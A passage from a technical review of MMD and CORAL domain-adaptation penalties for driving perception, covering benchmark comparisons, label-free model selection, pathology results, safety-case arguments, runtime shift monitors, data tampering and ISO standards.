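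When Cui and colleagues removed MMD from the selective method, the difference in error between the cities grew by 0.19 to 0.34 metres. This is the best evidence in their paper that MMD can help a planner, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper's results are inconsistent. For LFM2-VL in Singapore, the full method has a difference of 2.37 metres in the ablation but 3.15 in the main comparison. The model without adaptation has a difference of 2.55 metres. The difference rose to 3.15 because adaptation reduced the error in Boston by more than it reduced the error in Singapore. A change in the difference between domains therefore does not reliably show whether a planner has improved. In Miami, the selective Qwen2-VL did slightly worse than the same model without adaptation.

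### The pattern across the studies

In studies that isolate the penalty's effect, results range from a gain of 6.2 points of IoU for cars in SqueezeSegV2 to a loss of 5.9 points of mean IoU with Utonia. The shuttle detector improved at one threshold and got worse at the other, and adding MMD to ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the planners' performance. No study shows that a penalty alone closes most of the performance gap to a network trained on target labels.

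Wu and colleagues had already corrected the largest known difference in the input when the alignment loss produced its gain in SqueezeSegV2. Developers can directly measure and correct missing points, beam counts and sensor height, and in the LiDAR studies such corrections usually helped more than any loss on unlabelled data. They also leave the alignment loss with less to match, which reduces the risk of matching the wrong things.

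A very small feature gap did not mean that adaptation had succeeded. The two cases with the closest match, the covariances in *BhopalMLS* and the planners trained with MMD alone, both lost accuracy. Detecting the loss required target labels in both cases, and in *BhopalMLS* it also required a comparison with a layer retrained without CORAL.

CORAL helped least with pedestrians. In SqueezeSegV2, it added 1.5 points for pedestrians and 6.2 for cars. On the shuttle, bird's-eye-view precision for pedestrians stayed at practically zero. With Utonia, the class of people and animals lost 27 points, while vehicles lost 2. The classes and sensors differ too much between experiments to support a firm rule, but an average over all classes, or a figure for cars alone, would have hidden each of these results.

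## How the penalties fare in controlled comparisons

In the driving studies, each team built its own baseline, and the gain from a penalty depended heavily on the rest of the pipeline. A controlled comparison gives every method the same network, data and number of tuning attempts. If there are no target labels, researchers also need a rule for choosing the penalty's weight and deciding when to stop training.

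### Tuning on labels that a developer would not have

Suppose a penalty has no effect, but target accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one point. Someone who trains 100 versions, scores them on the target labels and reports the best one will show a gain of about 2.5 points over a source-only model trained once. Choosing by target labels also makes a real effect look larger, because it allows them to find the weight at which the penalty helps most. A developer without target labels can't find that weight the same way.

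In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check* (2021), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim examined 49 papers from leading conferences, 35 of which came with official code. For 30 of those 35, the code chose models by their accuracy on the full set of target labels, and for three more it used target labels in part. Six papers reported using one of three label-free selection methods, but the code for five of them used target labels.

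Musgrave and colleagues then re-implemented the algorithms from 20 papers. For each method and each source-target pair, they tried 100 random settings, trained four more networks with the best one, and averaged the five results. They still selected on target labels here, so the figures show roughly the best each method can do. They are accuracies in per cent on target images held out from training:

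| Method | Plain digits to digits on photographs | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 57.7 | 81.3 | 62.6 |
| CORAL | 69.6 | 83.2 | 63.2 |
| MMD | 72.4 | 85.1 | 65.0 |
| Joint MMD | 64.8 | 85.5 | 64.6 |
| Adversarial alignment | 93.8 | 86.7 | 65.7 |
| Best method in each column | 95.9 | 88.7 | 69.8 |

Both penalties beat the source-only model on average, but only slightly on the two photograph collections. CORAL scored below the source-only model on 6 of the 18 photograph pairs and MMD on 3. In the student replication, *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition*, Deep CORAL also scored below the unadapted network on three of six pairs. The joint penalty of Long and colleagues gained 4.2 points on Office-31 in this comparison, compared with 8.2 in their own paper, and its lead over ordinary MMD almost disappeared.

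A simpler method did better than either penalty on the photographs. It only rewards confident predictions on the target domain, without comparing the two domains' features, and it reached 85.8% on Office-31 and 66.7% on Office-Home. These results suggest that comparing distributions is not what limits accuracy on these photo datasets. The method is not a safe replacement, though, because it scored slightly below the source-only model on the digits.

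### What label-free selection costs

Without target labels, one has to select models by a proxy for target accuracy. Musgrave and colleagues tested three:

- Information maximisation takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is high when a network is confident about each target image but spreads its predictions over many classes.
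- Deep embedded validation computes the loss on held-out source images and gives more weight to those that resemble the target.
- Soft neighbourhood density measures whether each target feature has many close neighbours, as it would if the features formed tight clusters.

Information maximisation and deep embedded validation can fail completely on the earlier example, in which target pedestrians and cyclists swap places and every target prediction is wrong. If the network is confident and half its predictions are "pedestrian", information maximisation reaches its highest possible value for two classes. Deep embedded validation gives a near-perfect score because the source loss is close to zero.

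Soft neighbourhood density failed on all eleven source-target pairs tested. For Office-31, it selected networks with a target accuracy of 3.2%, the same as random guessing among 31 classes. A network that puts all target images in one cluster scores very well on this measure. Discarding every network with less than 98% of the source-only model's source accuracy did not help, because the selected networks still did well on the source.

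With the same filter, the networks selected by information maximisation averaged about 78% over the six Office-31 pairs, while the best available networks averaged about 90%. The source-only model in the table above reached 81.3%, though on a different set of images.

Those figures allow the proxy to choose between algorithms as well as settings. If the developer has already decided on a penalty, the loss is smaller but still large compared with the gain:

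| Penalty | Average gain over source-only, tuned on target labels | Average loss from the best proxy | Average loss from the worst proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 2.4 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| MMD | 4.5 | 8.7 | 20.6 |

Both kinds of average cover the same eleven pairs but come from separate runs, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to the outcome. Still, a developer who trusts a proxy could easily end up with a worse network than the unadapted one. For both penalties, the best proxy was soft neighbourhood density with its sign reversed. Musgrave and colleagues added this reversed version only after using the labels to find that high scores tended to go with low accuracy.

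Newer proxies have not removed the problem. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) found that even the best proxies tend to pick suboptimal checkpoints, in many cases with lower accuracy than the unadapted model. *SKADA-Bench* (2024) includes the choice of proxy in its benchmark, evaluating methods under both realistic label-free selection and selection with target labels.

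### Domains that training never sees

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses a harder test, a benchmark called DomainBed. Models are trained on labelled data from several domains and no data from the test domain, not even unlabelled images. MMD and CORAL can therefore only align the training domains with one another, in the hope that the resulting features also work in a new one. A driving equivalent would be aligning features from Boston and Pittsburgh, then deploying in Singapore without any recordings from there.

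DomainBed covers seven image collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave each method 20 random settings per test domain and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. They also compared three ways of selecting a model. The table gives average accuracies in per cent, and "no penalty" means ordinary training on the pooled source domains:

| How the model was selected | No penalty | CORAL | MMD |
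|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8 | 63.9 | 64.7 |
| Labels from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.4 |

Each penalty changes the average by less than one point, while the selection rule changes it by several. MMD's leads in the last two rows come entirely from one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between images and labels differs by domain. Without it, MMD falls 0.3 to 0.4 points behind ordinary training. CORAL stays ahead in all three rows, by 0.3 to 0.8 points.

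Ordinary training did so well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz took more care with it than earlier authors had. They used a larger network, tuned it carefully and strongly augmented the training images with random crops, flips and colour changes. With this setup, ordinary training beat the best previously published results on four standard collections.

The selection rule that leaves out one domain at a time best matches the situation of a company with labelled recordings from several cities. It performed worst here, but most of the drop again came from Colored MNIST. On the other six collections, ordinary training scored only 0.8 points lower with this rule than with selection on held-out data from the training domains.

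### Unlabelled data from real deployments

DomainBed is a hard test of generalisation, but it leaves out the unlabelled target data that alignment is meant to use. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) provides such data. The original WILDS benchmark collects shifts that occur in real use, such as a new hospital or country, and tests on domains held out from training. The extension, WILDS 2.0, adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the original datasets.

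Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method on labelled data from a third group of domains, neither source nor target. This is a realistic compromise, since a developer may well have labels from one more city but not from the city of deployment. They ran CORAL, in a version that penalises differences in both means and covariances, on six datasets:

| Task and shift | Score | Source-only model | CORAL |
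|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new camera locations | F1 | 32.2 | 27.9 |
| Tumours in tissue patches, new hospital | accuracy | 82.0 | 77.9 |
| Land use from satellites, later years | accuracy in the worst region | 34.8 | 34.1 |
| Wealth from satellites, new countries | correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Activity of molecules, new structures | average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 |
| Product reviews, new reviewers | accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers | 54.2 | 53.3 |

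CORAL scored lower than the source-only model on all six datasets. The differences for hospitals and land use lie within the variation between runs, but those for animals and molecules are well outside it. Unlike the other datasets, the animal dataset had no unlabelled images from the target domain, only from other cameras, which may explain part of that loss. Sagawa and colleagues also checked their implementations on a standard shift from photographs to sketches, and CORAL was the only method that failed to beat the source-only model. Their results may therefore reflect how they set CORAL up as well as the shifts themselves.

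The hospital row also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. CORAL with data augmentation reached 77.9%, below the 82.0% of a source-only model with the same augmentation. Compared with a source-only model without augmentation, which reached 70.8%, CORAL would appear to gain 7.1 points.

Other methods did improve results on two datasets by using unlabelled data. On the hospital shift, a form of self-training called Noisy Student reached 86.7%, and pre-training on the unlabelled images before fine-tuning on the source data reached 91.4%. Both methods also beat the source-only model on land use.

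### Stronger baselines for fog and simulated streets

Comparisons of object detectors underwent a similar correction. In *Align and Distill*, Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024) argue that adaptation researchers trained their own detectors with strong augmentation and a running average of the network's weights over training, but used neither for the source-only model. Neither technique requires target data, and adding both to the source-only model raised its average precision on Foggy Cityscapes, a version of Cityscapes with artificial fog, by 7.2 points.

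Kay and colleagues re-implemented five leading methods with the same detector and training settings. When adapted from video-game images to Cityscapes, all five scored below a rebuilt source-only model, which was trained only on the video-game images. Only their new method, ALDI++, scored above it. In fog, ALDI++ came within 0.4 points of a detector trained on labelled foggy images, while the five older methods closed less than half the gap between the source-only model and that detector.

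Kay and colleagues also measured the effect of feature alignment, using adversarial alignment of whole images and individual objects. They did not test MMD or CORAL. The source-only detector scored 59.1 in fog. Alignment alone raised this to 61.7, self-training alone to 63.7, and both together to 63.9. Alignment therefore added 2.6 points by itself but only 0.2 on top of self-training, which is about the variation between runs. It also made training less stable, so they left it out of ALDI++.

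Zheng and colleagues had gained 16 points in fog with adversarial alignment, but from a much lower baseline. The two gains are not directly comparable because the networks, pretraining and image sets differ, but a source-only detector with modern training scored far above their adapted one. Artificial fog also favours alignment, because it leaves the streets and the number of pedestrians unchanged.

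Self-training has weaknesses too. In this detector, a slowly changing teacher copy of the network predicts boxes on each target image, and the student learns to reproduce them on an altered version of the same image. When the alterations were only flips and changes of scale, the student scored 52.6, well below the source-only model. It beat that model only when the alterations also hid parts of the image.

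None of these comparisons directly measures what MMD or CORAL would add to a self-trained detector. In the comparison by Musgrave and colleagues, both averaged lower than adversarial alignment on all three groups of images, so there is little reason to expect either to add more than 0.2 points. All the detector figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Kay and colleagues tuned on target labels, as they say all previously published work on adapting detectors did.

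### What larger pretrained networks leave to gain

Pretraining reduces the problem that the penalties are meant to solve. Kay and colleagues replaced their ResNet-50 backbone with VitDet, a transformer. Trained only on clear images, the new detector outperformed every adapted detector built on ResNet-50. The performance gap between training on clear images and training on labelled foggy ones shrank, and only two of the adaptation methods tested, ALDI++ and one other, still improved on training with clear images alone. Yet ALDI++ fell further short of the detector trained on foggy images than it had with ResNet-50.

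These results date from 2024, so ALDI++ may no longer be the leading detector. The 2026 driving experiments with Concerto, Utonia and the path planners used much larger pretrained networks and gave the penalties little support.

Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *AdaptMIL*, a study of classifying lung cancers from microscope slides. A slide can contain billions of pixels, so a pretrained encoder first turns each small patch into a vector. An attention module then combines these vectors into one for the whole slide, using a weighted average with learned weights. Hospitals prepare and scan tissue differently, so a classifier trained on slides from one hospital does worse on another's.

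Vardi and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and tried two ways of adding a penalty. The direct way trains everything after the encoder at once, with the task loss and the penalty on the slide vectors. AdaptMIL separates the work into two stages. First it trains a projection layer, which transforms the patch vectors, using the penalty and a plain average over patches. Then it freezes that layer and trains the attention module on source labels alone, without a penalty. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two cancer types) over 30 pairs of hospitals, for three encoders:

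| Training | UNI | CONCH-1.5 | H0-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 79.8 | 86.0 | 84.3 |
| CORAL, direct | 73.0 | 82.2 | 64.9 |
| MMD, direct | 82.2 | 86.8 | 80.9 |
| CORAL, two stages | 85.2 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
| MMD, two stages | 85.8 | 88.4 | 87.6 |
| Trained on the target hospital | 87.0 | 88.9 | 91.4 |

With two-stage training, MMD did best with two of the three encoders and CORAL did best with the third. MMD recovered more than 80% of the accuracy lost between hospitals with UNI and CONCH-1.5, and just under half with H0-mini. Part of the gain comes from the two-stage schedule. With UNI, two-stage training without a penalty reached 81.4%, so MMD accounts for 4.4 points of the 6.0-point gain.

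The direct method failed because the attention module reduced the feature gap by changing which patches the network used. With UNI and MMD, the 50 patches with the most weight received 2.8 times as large a share of the total as in source-only training. In one pair of runs, direct training ended 3.2 points below the source-only model and two-stage training ended 17.7 points above it. A developer could not have identified the better run from the training losses, because the task loss and the MMD followed similar curves under both methods.

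Two-stage training was not very sensitive to the penalty's weight. With UNI, every MMD weight from 0.5 to 20 gave a gain of 5.1 to 6.0 points, and every CORAL weight from 1 to 20 gave a gain of at least 3.2. If this held in other settings, there would be little need to tune the weight without labels.

With CONCH-1.5, two-stage MMD lowered accuracy for 11 of the 30 pairs, and its average gain was not statistically significant. Vardi and colleagues also tried TITAN, which includes a pretrained network for combining patches. Trained only on source data, it reached 90.7%, 1.6 points below training on the target hospital, and two-stage MMD added 0.2 points. The penalties added the least where pretraining had already helped the most, as with the transformer detector in fog.

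### How slides differ from streets

Alignment does not reliably work in pathology. CORAL lost 4.1 points on tissue patches in WILDS 2.0, and most of the direct attempts in AdaptMIL failed. Class frequencies also differ between the hospitals, with one of the two cancer types making up 70% of the slides at one hospital and 32% at another. Freezing the encoder can't be the whole explanation, because CORAL did harm in the *BhopalMLS* experiment, where the backbones were also frozen.

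The type of task probably matters more. A pathology slide needs only one label and many of its patches show similar tissue, so averaging over patches keeps much of what the classifier needs, whereas averaging a street scene over all positions loses almost all information about a pedestrian. The slide classifier also doesn't have to place boxes, and CORAL did not seem to help the shuttle detector do that.

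Much of the feature gap between driving domains also lies outside the objects. Son and Kusari plotted a detector's features for vehicles and their surroundings in Cityscapes and in CARLA. The vehicle features from the two domains were close together, while the background features were far apart. The detector, trained on Cityscapes, had an average precision of 41.1 on CARLA, compared with 88.6 for one trained on CARLA. They attribute part of this difference to the backgrounds, so aligning the backgrounds might help, provided they do not outweigh the vehicles in the penalty.

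The two-stage schedule could carry over to driving more easily than the results. A driving team could train a small layer with the penalty on top of a frozen backbone, freeze that layer, and then train the detection head on source labels alone, so that the head could no longer change to satisfy the penalty. The team would still need to give pedestrians enough weight in the penalty during the first stage, and would still need labelled target scans to check whether the detector had improved.

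## What the penalties can contribute to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For an automated vehicle, that setting is its operational design domain, which specifies the roads, speeds, weather and light in which it may drive itself. MMD and CORAL could support this argument in three ways. They could be used in training, where they may lower the error rate, as evidence that the network represents simulated and real data similarly, or for monitoring, by comparing data from the road with data from development.

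A network trained with CORAL has to pass the same tests on target data as any other, so using a penalty in training needs no special argument. But Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, point out that fine-tuning changes a network's weights, which makes earlier validation obsolete. A company that adapts its detector to each new city therefore has to verify it again each time. Since most safety mechanisms address only one weakness, Houben and colleagues expect the safety argument for a complex system to combine several of them.

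### Two requirements for a driverless train

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) shows how comparing features could serve as evidence. The example is a driverless regional train with a network that marks the track in camera images. Real images of dangerous situations such as accidents are scarce, so developers also train and test on synthetic ones. They then have to show that the difference between synthetic and real images does not make the train less safe.

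One requirement limits the difference in performance:

$$|PI(D_{\text{real}})-PI(D_{\text{synth}})|\le\varepsilon_1,$$

where $PI$ is the network's mean IoU on each set of images. The other limits the difference in activations:

$$\Delta(P_{\text{real}},P_{\text{synth}})\le\varepsilon_2,$$

where $P_{\text{real}}$ and $P_{\text{synth}}$ are the distributions of neuron activations at chosen layers, and $\Delta$ is some distance between distributions. MMD or the CORAL loss could fill that role.

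Schnitzer and colleagues added the activation requirement because a performance comparison depends heavily on which real images are in the test set. If the activations differ by more than $\varepsilon_2$, they treat the synthetic data as questionable. The requirement therefore tests the synthetic images, and a network can meet it without being accurate.

They give no formula for the limits, which a team of AI, safety and railway experts sets for each application. They do not claim that these measurements are sufficient, and their method does not estimate the probability of harm. Both sets of images must be large enough and have similar proportions of weather conditions and objects on the track. If the proportions differ, label shift could raise the activation distance even when every synthetic image is perfectly realistic.

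A team that checks the activation limit with a significance test and accepts "no difference found" can pass by collecting very few images. The test's p-value may also fail to show how large a difference is. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an MMD test on artificial data gave a p-value of 0.951 for two matching samples, but 0.016 both for two samples with a small local difference and for two that differed a lot.

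Lu and colleagues prefer to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. Its accuracy was 53.1% for the local difference and 64.9% for the large one. Doubling the excess over 50% gives a lower limit on the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions, here about 6 and 30 percentage points (ignoring sampling error). But a safety argument needs an upper limit, since a better classifier might find a larger difference. With MMD and a fixed kernel, a team can calculate an upper confidence limit and require it to be below $\varepsilon_2$. Having fewer images would then make the requirement harder to meet.

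### From a small gap to a safe network

Even if a team has done this properly, a gap below the threshold does not by itself show that the network is safe here, because that conclusion relies on several premises that the measurement does not support.

To count as evidence in a safety case, the measurement should be independent of training. If the network was trained to minimise the CORAL loss, a low CORAL loss is weak evidence, since training may have lowered it without making the network more accurate on the target. The evidence is weaker still if the loss is measured on the same scans used in training. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a simulated pedestrian emergency braking system. It follows AMLAS, a process from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components, which requires a final test on data that has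 not influenced training. Unlabelled target scans used in an alignment penalty do influence training, so a team can't label them later and use them for that test.

The argument also holds only if the average describes the cases that matter. Suppose 0.1% of frames show a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and only the features of those frames change between simulator and street. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between the two domains can then be at most 0.001 × √2, or 0.0014, however far those features move. Detecting a difference of that size with the conservative threshold of Gretton and colleagues would take about 12 million independent frames from each domain. At ten frames per second, that is 330 hours of driving, and more would be needed in practice because consecutive frames are far from independent.

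A feature gap does not measure how severe a perception error is. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, distinguish hazardous misperceptions from benign ones. Missing a car close to the vehicle may cause a crash, while missing one far away may do no harm, yet both could change the features by the same amount.

The argument also depends on the target sample covering the operational design domain. Scans recorded in July contain no snow, low winter sun or salt on the sensor cover, so a gap measured on them does not account for those conditions. The source can also be incomplete. Borg and colleagues found that their simulator particularly limited the validity of negative examples, the objects that a detector should not mistake for a pedestrian. If the statues, posters and bin bags found on real streets are missing from both the source and the target sample, the measured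 gap can still be small.

Finally, the argument holds only if a network that treats two domains alike also treats both correctly. A track detector with a mean IoU of 41% on synthetic images and 40% on real ones easily meets a two-point limit on the performance gap, although both scores are low. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, describe a network that misses the same pedestrian in a real image and in its synthetic copy. By their definition, the synthetic image is faithful because it reproduces the real failure, which makes it a good test image, but the network is still dangerous.

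Cheng and colleagues also point out that similar features do not guarantee the same output. For example, a detector that reports a pedestrian whenever a feature exceeds 0.5 will report one at 0.51 but not at 0.49. The feature distributions of the two domains can also match exactly even when the classes are swapped between them.

### Evidence that would carry more weight

Measuring the gap with layers and kernels that training did not use makes the result more informative. For example, the earlier features {−1, −1, 2} and {1, 1, −2} have a CORAL loss of zero. After a ReLU they become {0, 0, 2} and {1, 1, 0}, with variances of 1.33 and 0.33 and a CORAL loss of 0.25. Measuring CORAL one layer later would therefore reveal a difference that the penalty did not detect, as would a Gaussian MMD at the original layer.

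Measuring the gap at later layers adds nothing if the full source and target distributions already match at the penalised layer. The distributions can still differ at earlier layers, but perhaps only in ways that the network rightly discards. A large gap on a held-out measure is therefore a reason to investigate, while a small one rules out some explanations for a low penalty but doesn't show that the network is accurate.

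Reporting separate gaps for each class and condition also helps. For the train, Schnitzer and colleagues list sensor noise, difficult lighting, dust or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric distortions, and require a minimum performance under each. A table of gaps by condition would reveal a problem with wet lenses that an overall figure hides. Reliably separating the classes requires labels, at least on the test set.

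Cheng and colleagues go further and compare individual objects. They converted 90 real KITTI images into synthetic versions of the same scenes, then counted the safety-relevant objects that a detector found in one version but not the other. They treated objects above a certain size as safety-relevant, which they call a simplification. For the SSD300 detector and images in the style of the CARLA simulator, the count ranged from 105 to 130, depending on contrast, brightness and sharpness. A feature gap cannot provide such a count. But the method requires matched pairs of images, and it doesn't count a pedestrian missed in both versions.

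Tests on labelled target data are still the strongest evidence, if they account for how dangerous each error is. Salay and colleagues criticise earlier safety cases for leaving out the link between errors and danger. One included a limit of 89 crashes per million miles for the vehicle and a claim that its detector identified traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them, but did not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

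One safety case template starts from a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception. It divides this limit among hazardous situations, such as turning left while the detector misses an oncoming car for several frames, and then divides each share among the conditions that affect perception. A team can then test the detector against the resulting maximum rate for each kind of error in each condition.

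An invented example shows why this matters. Two networks detect pedestrians near the vehicle:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Chance that a miss causes a crash | Missed by network A | Missed by network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2% |
| Rain at night | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 5% |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives 11 crashes per million encounters for network A and 4.4 for network B, even though A misses slightly fewer pedestrians overall (1.95% against 2.15%).

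Such tests need enough labelled cases in each condition. To claim with 95% confidence that a network misses fewer than 5% of pedestrians in rain at night, a team needs 59 independent encounters without a miss. Measuring the feature gap for each condition takes little computation and can help the team choose which conditions to label first. The gap should not be the only criterion, since some conditions with a small gap may still be dangerous.

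Road tests have a similar problem when two versions of a system encounter different traffic. Lu and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of scenario that are more common in the target setting. Like other weighting methods, theirs works only if the available tests include every kind of target scenario. It also assumes that scenarios with the same features have the same expected outcome in both settings, and alignment can undermine that assumption.

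Tests of the whole vehicle are also necessary. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small vehicle with a camera and a depth sensor around indoor tracks, and repeated the scenarios in simulation and in set-ups that mixed real and simulated elements. Some failures did not carry over from one set-up to another. Inserting virtual obstacles into real sensor data came closest to real driving. Differences in what the sensors perceived affected driving more than differences in how the vehicle responded to commands. This supports working on the perception gap, but also suggests measuring how that gap affects the vehicle's driving.

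### Monitoring a stream of frames

No test before release covers every situation a vehicle will meet. Houben and colleagues mention a cycling race and a carnival as events that differ strongly from training data. A monitor based on MMD would store a reference set of features from development, collect features from a window of recent frames, and raise an alarm when the MMD between the two sets exceeds a threshold.

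The threshold determines the rate of false alarms. Suppose the vehicle records ten frames per second, the window holds 100 frames, and the threshold gives a false alarm in 1% of windows. The monitor then tests 360 windows per hour and raises 3.6 false alarms per hour. Reducing this to one false alarm per 1,000 hours requires a rate of one in 360,000 windows. The threshold would have to be much higher, so the monitor would miss smaller shifts.

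The threshold should be set using windows of consecutive frames from recordings of normal driving, including tunnels and traffic jams. The usual method, shuffling frames between the window and the reference set, does not work here. A window of 100 consecutive frames shows a single street, while the reference set covers many, so the two differ even when nothing is wrong.

The other drawback is delay. In the example, the window takes ten seconds to fill, and a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in that time. Overlapping windows can shorten the wait, but the new frames still have to outweigh the old ones. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compares detectors on windows of 10 to 1,000 images, or 1 to 100 seconds at this frame rate. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), detection generally improved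 with larger windows, though one of the tests did well even at the smallest size. The reported delays include only computing time, because the time needed to fill a window depends on the application.

A single frame is not enough for an MMD monitor to detect a change in distribution. With only one target vector, the unbiased estimate would divide by zero, and the biased estimate depends only on how similar that frame is to the reference frames. This makes the biased estimate a simple outlier score, which can be useful, but the detector can still miss a pedestrian in a frame that scores as ordinary. Treating each position in the frame as a sample would provide thousands of vectors, but they would all come from one scene, and nearly every scene differs from the average of many.

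The best available measurements come from monitors that don't use MMD. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) reports a monitor that detected a change in camera angle in all 100 trials, after 21.8 time steps on average. It raised two false alarms (0.67%) in 300 trials without a shift, on images from an aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator. Its guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm over the long run to 1%. A vehicle that runs for thousands of hours needs this kind of guarantee, because false alarms can accumulate under a 1% limit per window.

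*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) runs two such tests side by side to distinguish a degraded sensor from a new environment. The distinction is useful because a dirty camera needs cleaning, while an unfamiliar environment may mean that the vehicle has left its operational design domain and should slow down or stop.

Alignment can also weaken monitoring, because a monitor on aligned features becomes less sensitive to differences between simulated and real scans, and perhaps to related differences. It seems better to place the monitor on an earlier layer or on a separate network without an alignment penalty. This placement will produce more alarms about changes the detector can handle, so developers would need labelled examples of several shifts to find out which alarms coincide with more errors.

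### Tampered target data

Unsupervised adaptation trains a network on unlabelled recordings, so anyone who can influence the recordings may be able to influence the network. Schnitzer and colleagues left malicious inputs out of the train's safety case because they considered such an attack very unlikely, but their reasoning concerns images the train sees in operation. A company that trains on scans collected from a large fleet or bought from others needs a separate argument about malicious training data.

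Most of the direct evidence comes from test-time adaptation, where a network keeps adjusting to the data it receives in use. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) found that making 5% of a batch malicious could cause wrong predictions on the untouched images. Its targeted attacks succeeded more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) found four common methods generally vulnerable. One of them, DUA, updates batch-normalisation statistics. Wu and colleagues did much the same for their LiDAR network, but only once, before use. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) continues this work on standard benchmarks but does not test deployed systems.

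Tampering can also affect adaptation done before deployment. *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (2024) studies attackers who control only the unlabelled target data and have no access to the source model. In *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) instead added manipulated examples to the labelled source data. With 10% manipulated data, target accuracy fell to almost zero in some cases because the adaptation methods aligned the wrong classes.

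It is less clear how vulnerable MMD and CORAL are. Neither was among the six methods that Mehra and colleagues tested or among the four test-time methods. The formulas suggest that extreme values affect CORAL more than MMD. If a channel has variance 1 in both domains and 5% of the target values are replaced by 10 and −10 in equal numbers, the target variance rises to 5.95 and the CORAL loss rises from 0 to 6.1. The same change can raise a Gaussian MMD by at most 0.05 × √2, or 0.071, because the kernel limits each vector's influence.

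That limit applies to the penalty's value, not to the errors of a network trained on it. An MMD of 0.071 gives a squared MMD of 0.005, about as large as the real shift in the earlier 64-channel example, so tampering on this scale could still matter. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) describes MMD estimates that resist outliers, some based on medians of group averages. These estimates protect less against manipulated scans whose features look normal. Sensible precautions are to record where each scan came from, to finish adaptation before the final verification, and to run that verification on labelled data from a trusted source.

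### What the standards require

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different parts of vehicle safety. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a working detector fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components. A LiDAR detector would need all three. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a system that estimates battery charge, because that system has no complex sensors.

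Domain shift falls within the scope of ISO 21448 because it can cause hazardous behaviour. According to Borg and colleagues, developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such behaviour, assess the risk, and change the system if the risk is too high. They then test the system in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, so tampered target data needs separate treatment.

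ISO/PAS 8800 deals with shifts more directly. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers following it should derive safety requirements from sources that include a definition of the possible inputs and any weaknesses discovered in operation. A shift that appears after release should therefore lead to new requirements. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) lists operational monitoring and human oversight among the standard's subjects, and presents a runtime monitor as a way to meet those clauses.

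Neither document gives limits for MMD or CORAL. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 states what developers must achieve but not how to verify it, and calls for synthetic edge cases to reveal gaps in the data and test how well a model generalises. Measuring activation distances could help justify those synthetic cases.

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this translation is missing for level 3 systems, which drive themselves under limited conditions and hand control back to a person on request. Without those error rates, a team can't derive a limit on the feature gap from the acceptable risk and has to rely on expert judgement, as Schnitzer and colleagues did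 for the train.
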